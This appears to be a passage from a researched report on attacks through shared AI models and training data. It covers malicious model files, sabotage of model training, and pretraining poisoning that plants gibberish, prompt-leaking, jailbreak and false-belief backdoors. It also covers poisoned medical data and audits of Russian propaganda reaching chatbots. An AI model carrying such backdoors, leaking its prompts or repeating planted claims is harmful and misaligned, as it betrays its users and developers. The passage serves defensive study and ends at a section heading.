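Developers share a trained model as one or more files that hold its weights. One common file format is pickle, which comes from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and the computer follows them as it loads the file. An attacker can add unrelated instructions, such as opening a connection that lets the attacker control the computer remotely. These run when the file loads, before the user has typed a prompt.

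Hugging Face hosted all the malicious files described below. It has developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores the weights without executable instructions. Many developers still use pickle because it is convenient.

Copying the weights from an infected file into a clean one would remove the hostile code without changing the model's answers. A backdoor trained into the model would survive the copying because it is in the weights.

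| | Malicious model file | Trained-in backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In code that comes with the weights | In the weights |
| When it acts | When someone loads the file | When the trigger appears in the model's input |
| How it does harm | By running on the user's computer | Through the model's answers or actions |
| Does scanning the file for hostile code help? | Often | No |
| Does a safer file format help? | Yes | No |

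### About a hundred suspicious models

In February 2024, the software security company JFrog published the best-known count of malicious model files, in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day and had found about 100 malicious ones. Most were in the format of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models.

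JFrog was inconsistent about how dangerous these models were. It said it had excluded false alarms and counted only models with "real, harmful payloads", but later in the same report it said most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug bounty hunters who wanted to show that they could run code. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac. The figure of 100 is therefore a reasonable count of models that ran code they shouldn't have, but it overstates the number of criminal attacks.

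One model worried JFrog more than the rest because it would have given someone at a real internet address full control of the user's computer. Even here the motive was unclear. The address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a very similar model, from what looked like a related account, carried a warning not to download it. JFrog thought researchers might have made the models, but noted that responsible researchers do not publish working attacks. Users complained about another model from the second account, and JFrog took this as a sign that the model had harmed people. Hugging Face blocked that model.

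To find out what the attackers wanted, JFrog set up a decoy computer containing fake secrets and let it connect to the attackers' server. Nobody sent the decoy any commands, and the connection ended after a day. The code worked, but JFrog never saw anyone use it to steal anything.

Hugging Face was already scanning pickle files at the time. It labelled suspicious files unsafe but still let people download them, so the scans protected users only if the scanner detected the problem and users paid attention to the label.

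In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag. Both contained code that would connect the user's computer to an outside address and hand over control. ReversingLabs had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to recognise the problem. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new technique than a finished attack, partly because neither imitated a popular model to attract downloads. It did not report any victims.

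The scanner works from a list of known dangerous functions, so it can fall behind as people discover others. ReversingLabs expected people to find more ways around it. Both companies sell products that detect malicious model files, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but Hugging Face's quick response suggests it took this gap seriously.

### Malware in a top-trending repository

The motive was clearer in a case from May 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), somebody had uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with a description copied almost word for word. The main difference was an added instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallet keys, and took screenshots.

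The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, believed the attackers had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script, and the number of victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

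HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. All six were uploaded on 24 April, and most were named after well-known models. Some of the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of an earlier campaign against users of npm, a large library of JavaScript code. This suggests that criminals who already attacked programmers through shared software had begun to attack them through shared AI models too.

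The PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023 also used a trusted name, but it did so to spread a model with altered weights. The Privacy Filter attackers did not need to alter a model because their malware came from a separate script. A safer model file format would therefore not have protected anyone who followed the instructions.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, fired an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company confirmed this in October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media, in a statement reported by Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked on the advertising technology team. ByteDance said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected.

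The posts had described a much larger incident, an attack on a cluster of more than 8,000 graphics processors that caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, ByteDance called this exaggerated and denied reports of more than $10 million in damage. Two days after ByteDance's statement, the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, still presented the $10 million figure as fact. ByteDance sued the intern in November for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

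The Star's report on the lawsuit, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), described an alleged attack on the infrastructure for training a large language model. But ByteDance had already said that its language models were unaffected, and former colleagues later named projects that generate images and video.

According to the South China Morning Post's report on the lawsuit, ByteDance said in an internal notice that the intern, surnamed Tian, had tampered with code to disrupt a research project's training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation.

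Tian Keyu gave a different account on a podcast in October 2026. According to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, he admitted using a GPT-written program to stop or freeze another intern's training runs. He said he did this about five times in ten days because the other intern was taking computing power from colleagues. He denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning".

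On the same day, former colleagues published a much more serious account. They alleged that Tian had secretly disrupted LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and Goku, a video-generation project, between March and the end of July 2024. Five people signed the account. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked into three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project, so they were well placed to know what happened but hardly neutral. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warned that the allegations were one side's account and that Tian had not yet publicly answered the details.

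Two of the allegations concern data. The first is that Tian added random noise to LlamaGen's training data so that the model could not connect words with pictures. The longer of Huxiu's two articles places the noise in text that the team had already converted into numbers for training, while the other places it in the program that did the converting. The second allegation is that he changed how Goku's training data was shuffled, so that the model trained on some of it many times and some of it not at all. That would have disrupted the training without changing any of the examples.

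If the longer account of LlamaGen is right, somebody deliberately altered training data, and the case would count as data poisoning in a broad sense. However, the aim would have been to make the training fail. The former colleagues do not allege that Tian planted false examples or a trigger, or that he tried to teach a model behaviour that its users would later encounter. ByteDance has confirmed only interference with code, and Tian has admitted to less than that.

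A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to return his wages, Huxiu reported. ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

Another insider was sentenced to prison for simple destruction, which can halt a project but does not poison a model. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported that an engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, appears to describe the same case. According to that entry, the engineer deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data to free up server space for personal use.

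Both cases bear on how realistic the attack in *Sleeper Agents* is, since it required full control of the fine-tuning. Some employees and interns evidently have enough access to disrupt a model's training for weeks, though neither of these insiders is known to have planted a behaviour.

### Has anyone released a model with a malicious backdoor?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone releasing a language model with a malicious backdoor trained into it, though this conclusion doesn't rest on an exhaustive search. The known examples are demonstrations, research models such as Rando and Tramèr's poisoned chatbots, and experiments with poisoned models for agents.

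AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* shows what a real case might look like. A researcher working alone with little equipment altered several coding models so that they behaved normally until someone asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models then put malicious code into every answer. The researcher saw nothing wrong in any test outside the kernel, so a programmer who never worked on it could use such a model for years without a problem.

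An absence of reports is weak evidence that no models have been backdoored, mainly because backdoors are hard to notice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model can appear normal until particular conditions arise. Scanners for malicious files don't help, since the file contains no hostile code. Even a user who triggered the backdoor might see only insecure code, which language models also write by accident. An investigator would then have to find the trigger and show that somebody had planted the behaviour on purpose, usually without access to the training data.

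Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. ByteDance did not publicly confirm its intern's dismissal until about two months later, when rumours forced it to.

The lack of publicly confirmed cases may tell us little. Suppose that ten released models contained malicious backdoors, and that investigators had a 5% chance of finding and publicly confirming each one. If those chances were independent, there would be a 60% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times) that the public had heard of none. If the chance of discovery were 50% instead, that probability would fall to about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

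The lack of known cases is some evidence that backdoored models are not causing widespread, obvious damage, since somebody would probably have traced one by now. Criminals also have easier options. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could steal passwords as soon as a victim ran their script, whereas a backdoor in a coding model works only if the victim keeps using the model, gives it the right task and accepts the result. Trained-in backdoors are therefore a poor choice for quick theft, but they may still suit a patient attacker with a particular target.

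## October 2024 to January 2025: poisoned pretraining data

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning that the researchers fully controlled. An outsider who can only put text on the web has a much harder task, because the model must learn the behaviour during pretraining and keep it through all later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained language models from scratch on poisoned data to test whether this can happen.

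Few researchers had pretrained models on poisoned data, because pretraining is expensive. Bowen and colleagues, for example, had simulated web poisoning by fine-tuning pretrained models on small datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models might respond quite differently to poisoned data when trained from scratch.

### Four attacks on models trained from scratch

The team trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The text came from an open collection described in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which contains about three trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. In the main experiments, the team poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 100 million.

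The imagined attacker can add documents to the training data but cannot choose when the model sees them, does not know how the developer built the model, and has no influence on post-training. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant in the chat formats of five existing models. The team used a different format in post-training, so the planted behaviour had to carry over to a new format.

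The team then turned every model into a chatbot using clean data, fine-tuning it on helpful and safe answers and training it on preference data. They compared the poisoned models with unpoisoned models that had gone through the same steps. Each of the four attacks had its own set of models.

| Target behaviour | Trigger? | What the researchers measured | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
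| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that were gibberish | Up to 100% with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that leaked | More than a hand-written attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that were unsafe | No consistent rise |
| Favouring a product or a false claim | No | How often the planted answer was the more probable one | Consistent rise |

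The paper counts an effect as persistent if the poisoned models still differ measurably from clean ones after post-training, which is a modest standard. For the models before post-training, it gives only sample outputs, because most of the effects are hard to measure in a model that is not yet a chatbot. The study therefore shows that three effects remained after post-training, but not how much post-training weakened them.

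### Gibberish and leaked prompts

The gibberish backdoor makes a chatbot useless whenever its input contains the trigger. A website owner might want this because putting the trigger on a page could stop chatbots from using that page when they find it in a search.

The researchers used another language model to measure each answer's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means, roughly, that the scoring model gave the average token less than a 1% chance of coming next. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were as predictable as those of clean models, and the two groups did not differ significantly on tests of general ability.

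The second backdoor makes a model repeat whatever is in its prompt. An attacker could use it to steal the confidential instructions or private documents that companies often give their chatbots. To measure how much of the prompt the model repeated, the researchers found the longest series of tokens that appeared in the same order in both the prompt and the answer, and divided its length by the prompt's. They allowed up to ten attempts and kept the best score.

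The poisoned models had to leak their prompts more than clean models did under a hand-written attack from earlier research. This was a demanding comparison because clean models also leak their prompts when asked in the right way. The larger poisoned models did leak more, but the 600-million-parameter model leaked less, possibly because small models are generally bad at following instructions.

In October 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues presented this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable to poisoning, although they had found no clear effect of model size on the other three behaviours. In the final version, which they published under the same title at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they limited the claim to prompt leaking.

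### Why the false beliefs needed no trigger

The poisoned chats in this attack paired ordinary questions with slanted answers and contained no trigger phrase. Nothing in them limited the slant to special circumstances, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. A trigger would not help someone promote a brand of printer, for example, because customers would never type the secret phrase.

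The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They picked at random which product to favour, and always favoured the false answer in the factual comparisons. For each pair they wrote 50 questions with the help of GPT-4o, used 40 in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. The test recorded which of two prepared answers, one for each side, the model rated as more probable.

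The poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, but the increase amounted to well under half of the comparisons at every model size. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

The word "belief" overstates what the test measured. Its questions were new, but they were about the same pairs as the poisoned data, and rating two prepared answers is easier than writing one. A model that prefers one printer brand in a direct comparison might not recommend it when asked an open question about printers.

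The poison was also very repetitive. Only 4,000 different exchanges (100 pairs with 40 questions each) filled about 100 million tokens, so each exchange must have appeared many times. Many developers delete duplicate text before training, which would have removed much of this poison. Rewording the exchanges would make them harder to remove, but the experiment didn't test whether more varied poison works as well.

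### The jailbreak that never formed

The fourth attack, like the one by Rando and Tramèr, aimed to make a chatbot comply with any harmful request when a secret phrase was added. The researchers put the phrase after requests from a standard set of harmful prompts and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues changed their explanation for this between the two versions of the paper. In October 2024, they wrote that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors had survived. In the final version, they say that post-training was not the cause, because the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before it. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text.

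*Sleeper Agents* raised the hypothesis that a backdoor planted through poisoned pretraining data could survive safety training. Given that correction, the jailbreak result isn't evidence against the hypothesis, because the backdoor never formed and there was nothing for safety training to remove. The gibberish and prompt-leaking results support the hypothesis for simple behaviours. It remained untested for jailbreaks, which are probably the harder case because safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The post-training was also lighter than Anthropic's and included no adversarial training.

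The models may have been too weak to learn a jailbreak. The team followed the recipe for OLMo, an open series of models, but stopped after about 5% of the full training. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight general tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of that size and 56% for the fully trained 1-billion-parameter version. The researchers considered their models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones. That seems fair for gibberish, which takes no skill to write, but much less so for a jailbreak, which requires a coherent answer to a request the model has never seen.

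They also suggested that jailbreaks may need more poison. More complicated backdoors can survive clean post-training in some cases. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which has Zhang as a senior author, studied agents and found that backdoors planted in pretraining did survive it, and that they worked more often in larger models.

### How little poison was enough

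The researchers then repeated the gibberish attack, cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of ten each time. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% of tokens as at 0.1%. The lowest rate at which it clearly persisted was 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

The paper's most quoted number, 0.001%, applies only to the attack that makes a model produce gibberish. The team tested only that attack because it was the most potent of the four and pretraining was too expensive to repeat the test for the others. The result does not show that 0.001% is enough to plant a false belief or make a model leak its prompt.

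It is also unclear how the 0.001% figure would apply to a larger dataset. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant about one million poisoned tokens, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the absolute amount. Souly and colleagues later separated the two.

### Could Wikipedia edits supply it?

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could probably poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues multiplied that by 4.3%, the figure they used for Wikipedia's share of OLMo's pretraining data, and estimated that Wikipedia edits alone could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset.

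The 4.3% is almost certainly a mistake. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, counted tokens differently and got 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, also 0.14%. Somebody seems to have read billions as a percentage.

| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
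| Share of Wikipedia an attacker could alter | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Wikipedia's share of the dataset | 4.3% | 0.14% |
| Share of the dataset an attacker could poison | 0.27% | 0.009% |

The corrected estimate is about 30 times lower. Developers often repeat Wikipedia during training, which would raise the estimate, but they would have to repeat it about 30 times to reach the original figure. OLMo's models trained on a two-trillion-token sample of the collection, and Wikipedia's share would have been below 0.2% even if that sample had kept every Wikipedia token. Copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere on the web could also raise the estimate, though a briefly visible edit would appear only in copies made while it was up or from the affected snapshot.

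The 6.5% figure is also high, because Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of articles, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat it as a share of tokens. These shares are equal only if the attacker replaces the whole text of each article. Inserting a sentence or two would poison far fewer tokens. The collection contains about 6.2 million encyclopaedia documents, so 6.5% is roughly 400,000 articles. The attacker would need to make almost five well-timed edits a second to poison that many during a Wikipedia snapshot, which takes nearly a day. Zhang and colleagues describe 6.5% as a minimum, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that a real attacker would reach it.

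The corrected figure of 0.009% is still nine times the rate at which the gibberish backdoor persisted. But it is about a tenth of the rate the researchers used for prompt leaking and false beliefs, so the argument that Wikipedia alone could supply enough poison fails for those attacks. An attacker could also publish poisoned web pages, and web pages make up about 81% of the tokens in the collection. Poisoning 0.1% of the whole collection would still take about three billion tokens, all of which would have to get past the developer's filters.

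### Medical falsehoods

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that simulated an attack by planting medical falsehoods in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount of false information could produce a harmful model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety website. AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company, puts the amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data, one-hundredth of the rate at which Zhang and colleagues had tested false beliefs.

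Such a small share can matter because the effect of the falsehoods depends mainly on how much other text covers the same subject. Suppose a dataset of 100 billion tokens contains ten million about a particular vaccine. An attacker who replaced 0.001% of the dataset, or one million tokens, with falsehoods about that vaccine would control about a tenth of the text about it. This invented example shows why a rare subject is easier to poison than a common one, and why a poisoning rate for the whole dataset can make an attack look weaker than it is.

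Standard medical benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of damage because they typically ask multiple-choice questions from across medicine. If five questions in a thousand touched on the poisoned subjects and the poison made the model get all five wrong, its score would fall by half a percentage point, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A model can also pick the right option in an exam and still give a patient bad advice in its own words.

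The researchers therefore checked models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. A program can pick out the medical claims in an answer and flag any that aren't in the graph. This requires no access to the training data or knowledge of what the attacker planted, and it can also catch errors that poisoning didn't cause.

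The graph may lack a treatment that doctors have only recently adopted, in which case the check would flag a correct answer. A relationship in the graph can also be true in general but dangerous for a particular patient, for instance because of the dose. Somebody also has to keep bad information out of the graph, although that is much easier than inspecting trillions of tokens of web text.

Carew, who reviewed the study for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, considered its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. Datasets differ in how much of their medical text comes from sources the public can edit, and in how much reliable text they contain to outweigh a falsehood. The 0.001% figure may therefore be too low or too high for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

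### Poison that does not contain its target

In all the attacks described so far, the poisoned documents contained examples of the behavior the attacker wanted. A developer who suspected a particular falsehood could at least search the training data for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a search can find nothing even when someone has poisoned the data.

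The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that a company had trained a model on their data without permission. They invented secret prompts and responses, then poisoned the data so that a model trained on it would link the prompts to the responses, although neither appeared in the data. This works because a model learns by making small adjustments to its weights, and different texts can cause similar adjustments. The poison was text that moved the weights in much the same direction as the secret prompts and responses would have.

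The researchers tested the method on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which they pretrained from scratch with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. To check for a secret, they gave the model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among its 20 most likely predictions. The secrets were random tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so an unpoisoned model would have roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of including the right token. The chance of it including three out of three would be about 1 in 15 billion. For the largest poisoned model, the probability of matching its result by chance was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>.

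That is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something from the poison, but it isn't an attack success rate. A token counts as a hit if it is among the model's top guesses, even if the model would have written a different one. Hiding the secret with the indirect method was less effective than placing it directly in the training data.

An attacker would also need to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, and have enough computing power to train a similar model first. The poison transferred between the three model sizes, but the researchers did not test it on models that divide text differently, or test whether the secrets survive post-training. The secrets were strings of random tokens, which are much less useful to an attacker than a harmful behaviour would be, though Bouaziz and colleagues warn that attackers might use the same approach to plant biases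 or vulnerabilities.

### What filters could catch

The poison in *Winter Soldier* was easy to filter for a different reason. It read like a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise the samples, and they expected that further work could make them harder to spot. They showed that poison need not contain its target, but not that such poison can also look like normal writing.

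Zhang and colleagues added their poison, unfiltered, to a collection that Soldaini and colleagues had already cleaned. A real attacker's pages would have to survive that cleaning. Its first stage discarded 84% of the crawled web data, mainly because it was not in English or repeated other text. Later stages removed paragraphs that did not end in punctuation, as well as sentences that a classifier labeled hateful or sexual.

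Filters of this kind would probably catch much of the gibberish. They might also remove some of the jailbreak examples, although the collection's toxicity filter did not cover Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues expected the prompt-leaking and false-belief documents to get past most filters because they are in normal English. That seems right for filters based on writing quality, but removing duplicates would probably have caught much of the false-belief poison.

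The medical falsehoods are more worrying than the gibberish, even though both attacks worked with 0.001% of the training data poisoned, because a quality filter can't detect that a well-written sentence about a drug is false. Developers could favour trusted medical sources, but they would lose a lot of useful text, and trusted sources contain errors too.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that large companies test their own full training processes, since nobody outside the companies can. A developer could plant several harmless backdoors in a large training run, at different poisoning rates, and see which remain in the finished model.

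## 2025: propaganda and other content planted on the public web

Alber and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in training data that they controlled. The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Nearly all the evidence about the network concerns chatbots that found its pages by live search, which would be retrieval poisoning. News reports often describe the network as an attempt to poison AI, but researchers know much less about whether any model has learned from its pages in training.

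### Millions of copied articles

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024, having identified five domains. A year later there were 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Most of the sites target a particular country, and others target a language, an international organisation or a head of state. They publish nothing original; software copies articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on many of the sites at once.

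The most quoted figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated this by counting the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in January and February 2025. The sites averaged 213 articles each, which the group scaled up to 97 sites and a full year. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, presented this projection as a count of articles published in 2024, and others have repeated that claim.

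The projection is rough because one Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. It is probably too low, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites. One of these, aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. But the same article often appears on many sites, so the number of different texts must be much smaller.

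### Were machines the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience was software, both search engine crawlers and the programs that collect text for training language models. It called the technique LLM grooming, which means publishing content in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it.

The group's main reason was that the sites seemed to have almost no human readers and made little effort to attract any. They had no search function, their pages scrolled badly, and their automatic translations contained obvious mistakes. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Only eight of the 67 sites with their own Telegram channel had more than 30 subscribers on it. Russian propagandists are willing to spend heavily when they want a human audience, so the group reasoned that this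 network must have another purpose. VIGINUM had also found that the sites used search engine optimisation to rank higher in search results.

All of this would also fit a cheap, badly run operation. A contractor who is paid by volume has little reason to fix the scrolling, and propagandists often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets. Search engine optimisation was common long before chatbots. The American Sunlight Project itself proposed two other motives, which could exist alongside the first. The network might be trying to saturate the web so that other writers quote and link to it, or to make people believe a claim by showing it to them in several places.

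The group also based its argument on timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. However, a footnote in the same report dates the founding to early 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of language models.

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, offered more direct evidence of intent. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials at a conference that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one pro-Russian propagandist had the idea, but not that the people who run the Pravda network share it, or that they were thinking of training data rather than search.

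### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that a Russian fake news network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard presented this as proof that Russian propaganda had "infected" Western AI.

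Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, because chatbots' answers can vary by chance and by location. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network.

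| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subjects of the prompts | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 5 prompts adapted from NewsGuard, 5 on obscure claims from the network, 3 on widely debunked claims |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Full prompts and coding rules public? | No | Yes |

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism seems inconsistent with NewsGuard's breakdown, which put debunked claims in a separate category. But without the coding rules, outsiders can't check how NewsGuard classified borderline answers, such as one that attributes a false claim to "some sources".

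The choice of prompts explains only part of the difference. The five prompts adapted from NewsGuard produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been 13%, still well under half of NewsGuard's. The rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the prompts, the chatbots tested, how the answers were coded, or changes to the chatbots in the weeks between the two tests. Neither audit is large enough to give a reliable rate for chatbots in general.

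The two numbers in the later audit also measure different problems. Nearly all the citations of the Pravda network came from Copilot, whereas the percentages imply that 14 of the 21 answers supporting a false claim came from Gemini. Only four answers used a link to the network to support a false claim. In the other 17, the chatbot may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training or made it up. The researchers thought it unlikely that the chatbots made the claims up, because several made the same errors, but the audit can't distinguish between claims found on other sites and claims learned in training.

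Citing the network can do harm even when the chatbot disagrees with it. In 30 of the 34 answers that cited the network, the chatbot did not use the link to support a false claim. But about a third of those 30 presented the network's stories as one side of conflicting reports, which could easily leave a reader thinking the matter was unresolved.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argued that data voids caused the citations. Data voids are topics with few reliable sources, so unreliable ones dominate search results. If a user asks about an alleged secret laboratory that no reputable newspaper has covered, a chatbot that searches the web will find only the sites that made or copied the allegation.

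The pattern of citations supports this. The prompts on widely debunked claims produced no links to the network, those from NewsGuard produced 14, and those on obscure stories from the network's own pages produced 20. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts.

That is good evidence that the network has not taken over what chatbots say about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because anyone who floods the web with propaganda would expect it to work best where it has the least competition. The void explains why a chatbot picks up a planted page, but somebody still had to plant it. Alyukov and colleagues replied to a version of this objection by arguing that a network deliberately exploiting voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything, including stories the Western press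 covers in detail. They are probably right that it does not aim at voids, though a network publishing thousands of articles a day will fill some by accident.

If the problem is a lack of reliable pages, newspapers and fact-checkers can write about obscure claims, and search companies can warn users when results are thin. If the problem is a particular network, a chatbot's developer can block its domains. Blocking works immediately for live search, but the sites can move to new addresses, as these have done several times.

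### Open state media and the wording of the question

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points*. For this study, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, each in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that he attributed to the Russian state, including RT, Sputnik and sites with links to Russian intelligence. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network, which suggests that the network is a small part of a larger problem.

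Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The 11% is more worrying than the 24%, because users who demand evidence for a pro-Russian view are asking for material that mostly Russian sources publish, while users who ask neutral questions are not.

This study counted citations and did not judge whether the answers were false. An answer that quotes RT to describe Russia's position would count, so the 18% can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33% or the 5% in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues.

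Later audits have produced rates that range even more widely, mostly because they asked about different things:

- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics chosen because mainstream outlets had barely covered them. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.
- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).
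- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

The Latvian study is the most useful of these for distinguishing the effects of search from those of manipulation. Citations of hostile sources did not become more common as the vote approached, as they should have if somebody had been planting pages to influence the election. The researchers concluded that the gap between languages came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources. Maristany de las Casas had found little difference between languages but did not test Russian.

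*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used an automated system to audit chatbots at scale and found that leading models repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the models did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attributed the earlier, higher figures mainly to small samples. A larger sample reduces random error, but the results still depend on which questions are asked. Chatbots can do well on the questions most people ask and still do very badly on those that fall in a data void.

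None of these rates measures poisoned training data. Most of the audits used chatbots that search the web, and a link in an answer shows only that the chatbot retrieved the page. To test whether a model learned the page's content in training, a researcher would have to switch search off or compare the model with one whose training ended before the page existed.

### Has the network reached training data?

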